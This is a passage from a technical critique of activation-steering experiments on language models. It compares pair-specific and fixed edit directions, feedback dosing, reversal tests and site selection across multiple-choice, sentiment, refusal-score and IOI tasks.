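The frozen edits did almost nothing, and carefully chosen sites were no better than random ones. Zhang interprets the high refitted scores as evidence that the sites are reusable. This is only partly convincing, because refitting random sites recovered about three quarters of the gap. The refit was also scored on the same 16 questions used to fit it. Fitting the strengths on eight questions and scoring them on the other eight would show how much of the 0.99 comes from the sites.

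The two columns for each category differ in both strengths and directions, so comparing them cannot show whether the strengths or the directions failed to carry over. A separate experiment on attention heads keeps the fitted strengths and changes only the directions. The next table gives its results for Coverage-Driver on new prompts, with eight random seeds per behaviour. P means pair-specific directions and F means fixed ones.

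| Behaviour | Relative error, P / F | Seeds within 0.4, P / F | Targets reached with feedback, P / F | Seeds passing reversal, P / F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, humanities | 0.19 / 1.01 | 8 / 0 | 46 / 8 of 48 | 8 / 0 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 0.17 / 1.03 | 8 / 0 | 47 / 7 of 48 | 8 / 0 |
| Sentiment | 0.17 / 0.75 | 8 / 0 | Not tested | 8 / 0 |
| Refusal score | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 21 of 40 | 0 / 0 |

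On the multiple-choice questions, the old strengths worked well with pair-specific directions, while fixed directions gave an error slightly above 1, the error with no edit. The directions are therefore the main problem, but good sites and strengths do not guarantee success. On a measure that scores each new IOI prompt separately, Driver-OMP's fitted strengths recovered only 0.39 with pair-specific directions, compared with 0.46 after refitting.

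### Feedback and reversal

The feedback test lets the dose change while everything else stays fixed. After each measurement, Zhang's controller for multiple choice sets

new dose = old dose + 0.15 × (target margin − measured average margin)

The feedback procedure starts at zero, makes at most 12 updates and counts a target as reached if the final average is within 0.3 of it. Each humanities seed had six targets, from −2 to 3. Six of the 48 combinations of seed and target were within tolerance before any edit. Of the remaining 42, feedback reached 40 with pair-specific directions but only two with fixed directions.

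The controller may have caused some of the failures. In the dose sweeps with fixed directions, the average margin fell as the dose rose in three of the eight humanities runs, so a controller that raises the dose to raise the margin would increase the error. Where the response is weak but in the right direction, 12 updates may be too few, since they bring the dose to only 12 × 0.15 × 2 = 3.6 if the error stays near 2. Checking the sign of the response first and allowing more updates would be a fairer test, although the larger doses could do a lot of damage elsewhere.

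The reversal test applies the negative of the edit to the target prompt and checks whether the readout moves back towards that of the source prompt. An edit passes if the resulting readout is at least twice as far from the target readout as from the source readout. For example, if the source margin is −3.5, the target margin is 4.5 and the reversed edit gives −1.5, the result is 6 from the target and 2 from the source. The ratio is 3, so the edit passes.

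With pair-specific directions, all three selectors passed on IOI in all ten seeds. Counting each selector with each seed as one case, they passed in 21 of 24 cases on the humanities questions and 23 of 24 on science and technology. With fixed directions, none of the multiple-choice or sentiment edits passed. For Coverage-Driver on the humanities, the average ratio with fixed directions was 0.14. If the readouts moved in a straight line, this would mean the reversed edit covered only 12% of the way back.

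The refusal edits failed in all 48 cases, even though every dose curve had risen steadily. A steady response in one direction therefore does not guarantee that the edit works in reverse.

### Why a partner prompt makes the task easier

Each of Zhang's multiple-choice pairs consists of a question and a copy in which the correct option is swapped with a wrong one. The difference between their activations may therefore amount to "less D, more B". Constructing such a pair requires knowing which option is correct, but a deployed edit is applied to a single question, without the answer or a swapped copy.

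Pair-specific directions give every prompt its own input, because the shared strengths multiply a vector tailored to that prompt. This also explains why random sites did so well after refitting, since many places in the model carry some of the difference between the pair's two versions.

Averaging probably removes most of this information. If one question needs "less D, more B" and another needs "less B, more D", the two directions cancel. Across a dozen questions, the average may reflect which letters happened to be correct most often in the fitting set. Applying it would help on some new questions and hurt on others, which fits the mix of rising and falling dose curves.

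Feedback has a milder form of the same problem, because calculating the multiple-choice margin requires the correct answers for the batch being steered. A refusal score requires no answer key, so feedback is more realistic for steering refusal.

Sentiment is an exception to the poor transfer of fixed edits. With eight attention heads and fixed directions, Coverage-Driver recovered an average of 0.94 of the gap on new sentences, compared with 0.11 for random heads. "More positive" is roughly the same change for every sentence, so averaging across sentences preserves it. But opposite errors on different sentences can cancel in the 0.94 average, and the relative error in the table is 0.75. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.54, so the edit undershot or overshot badly in some runs.

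The refusal results partly fit this explanation. Pair-specific and fixed directions gave the same error, which suggests that the difference between harmful and harmless instructions is similar across pairs. Neither worked well, so a consistent direction is not enough.

Ernst and colleagues provide stronger evidence that fixed edits can transfer. Their 64-neuron edits worked well on new prompts with the same shifts and strengths throughout. Those edits specify the task, and the model still computes each answer. Zhang's recovery of 0.02 therefore shows that fixed edits fail when the required change differs from prompt to prompt, not that they fail in general.

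### Making an edit carry over

A simple check before any search is whether the pair-specific directions agree. If n directions of length one have an average pairwise cosine of c, the length of their mean is

√[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

For 12 prompts with c = 0.8, the mean has length 0.90, so a fixed direction keeps most of what the pairs have in common. With c = 0, the length is 0.29, and averaging loses most of each direction. An experimenter can calculate this length at every site from activations the search already needs, and drop the sites where the mean is short.

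Where the directions differ, the edit has to depend on the prompt. Zhang proposes learning rules that compute directions without a partner prompt. Clamping a feature adapts only the size of the edit to the prompt. A more flexible rule could compute the whole edit from the current activation h, for example as Wh + b, with a matrix W and a vector b learned from training pairs. LoReFT, which outscored every fixed direction in the AxBench comparison, also computes its edit from the current activation. But it has more trained parameters than a fixed direction, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its higher score comes from adapting the edit to the context.

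Such rules make the size of the set harder to interpret. A rule with millions of parameters at a single site counts as one candidate, but it may perform much of the computation itself, so its parameters should be counted too. A rule also cannot supply an answer that is absent from both the model and the training pairs.

Refitting is practical when a few labelled examples from the new setting are available, because eight candidates have only eight strengths to fit, and changing the dose alone means fitting one number. But refitting the strengths cannot correct directions that point the wrong way on half the prompts, so the experimenter may also have to recompute the directions from the new examples.

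Selection can also favour stable features. Suppose feature X raises the margin by 2 on each of four prompts, while Y changes it by 6, −1, 5 and −2. Both have an average effect of 2, but only X is likely to help on a fifth prompt. Penalising variation across prompts would rank X first. For SAE features, the experimenter can also train several dictionaries and keep only the directions that reappear in most of them.

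Repeating the search on different prompts shows which sites recur. Network control has a similar measure, the probability that a node belongs to a minimum driver set, which Zhang and colleagues call control capacity. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Zhang ran the selection with five seeds and five size limits. Two attention heads at the final token, head 9 in layer 9 and head 7 in layer 10, each appeared in 15 of the 25 sets. Wang and colleagues had already identified both as part of the IOI circuit. The first copies the correct name, and the second makes the model less likely to predict it.

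Recurrence alone did not make the edit reliable. Zhang started with the layer 9 head and added up to six others as backups. Adding the first backup raised the average error, relative to the target margin, from 0.59 to 0.70, but adding more lowered it to 0.35. With all seven heads, the error was still above 0.3 on 29 of the 64 prompts, even though the directions were specific to each pair.
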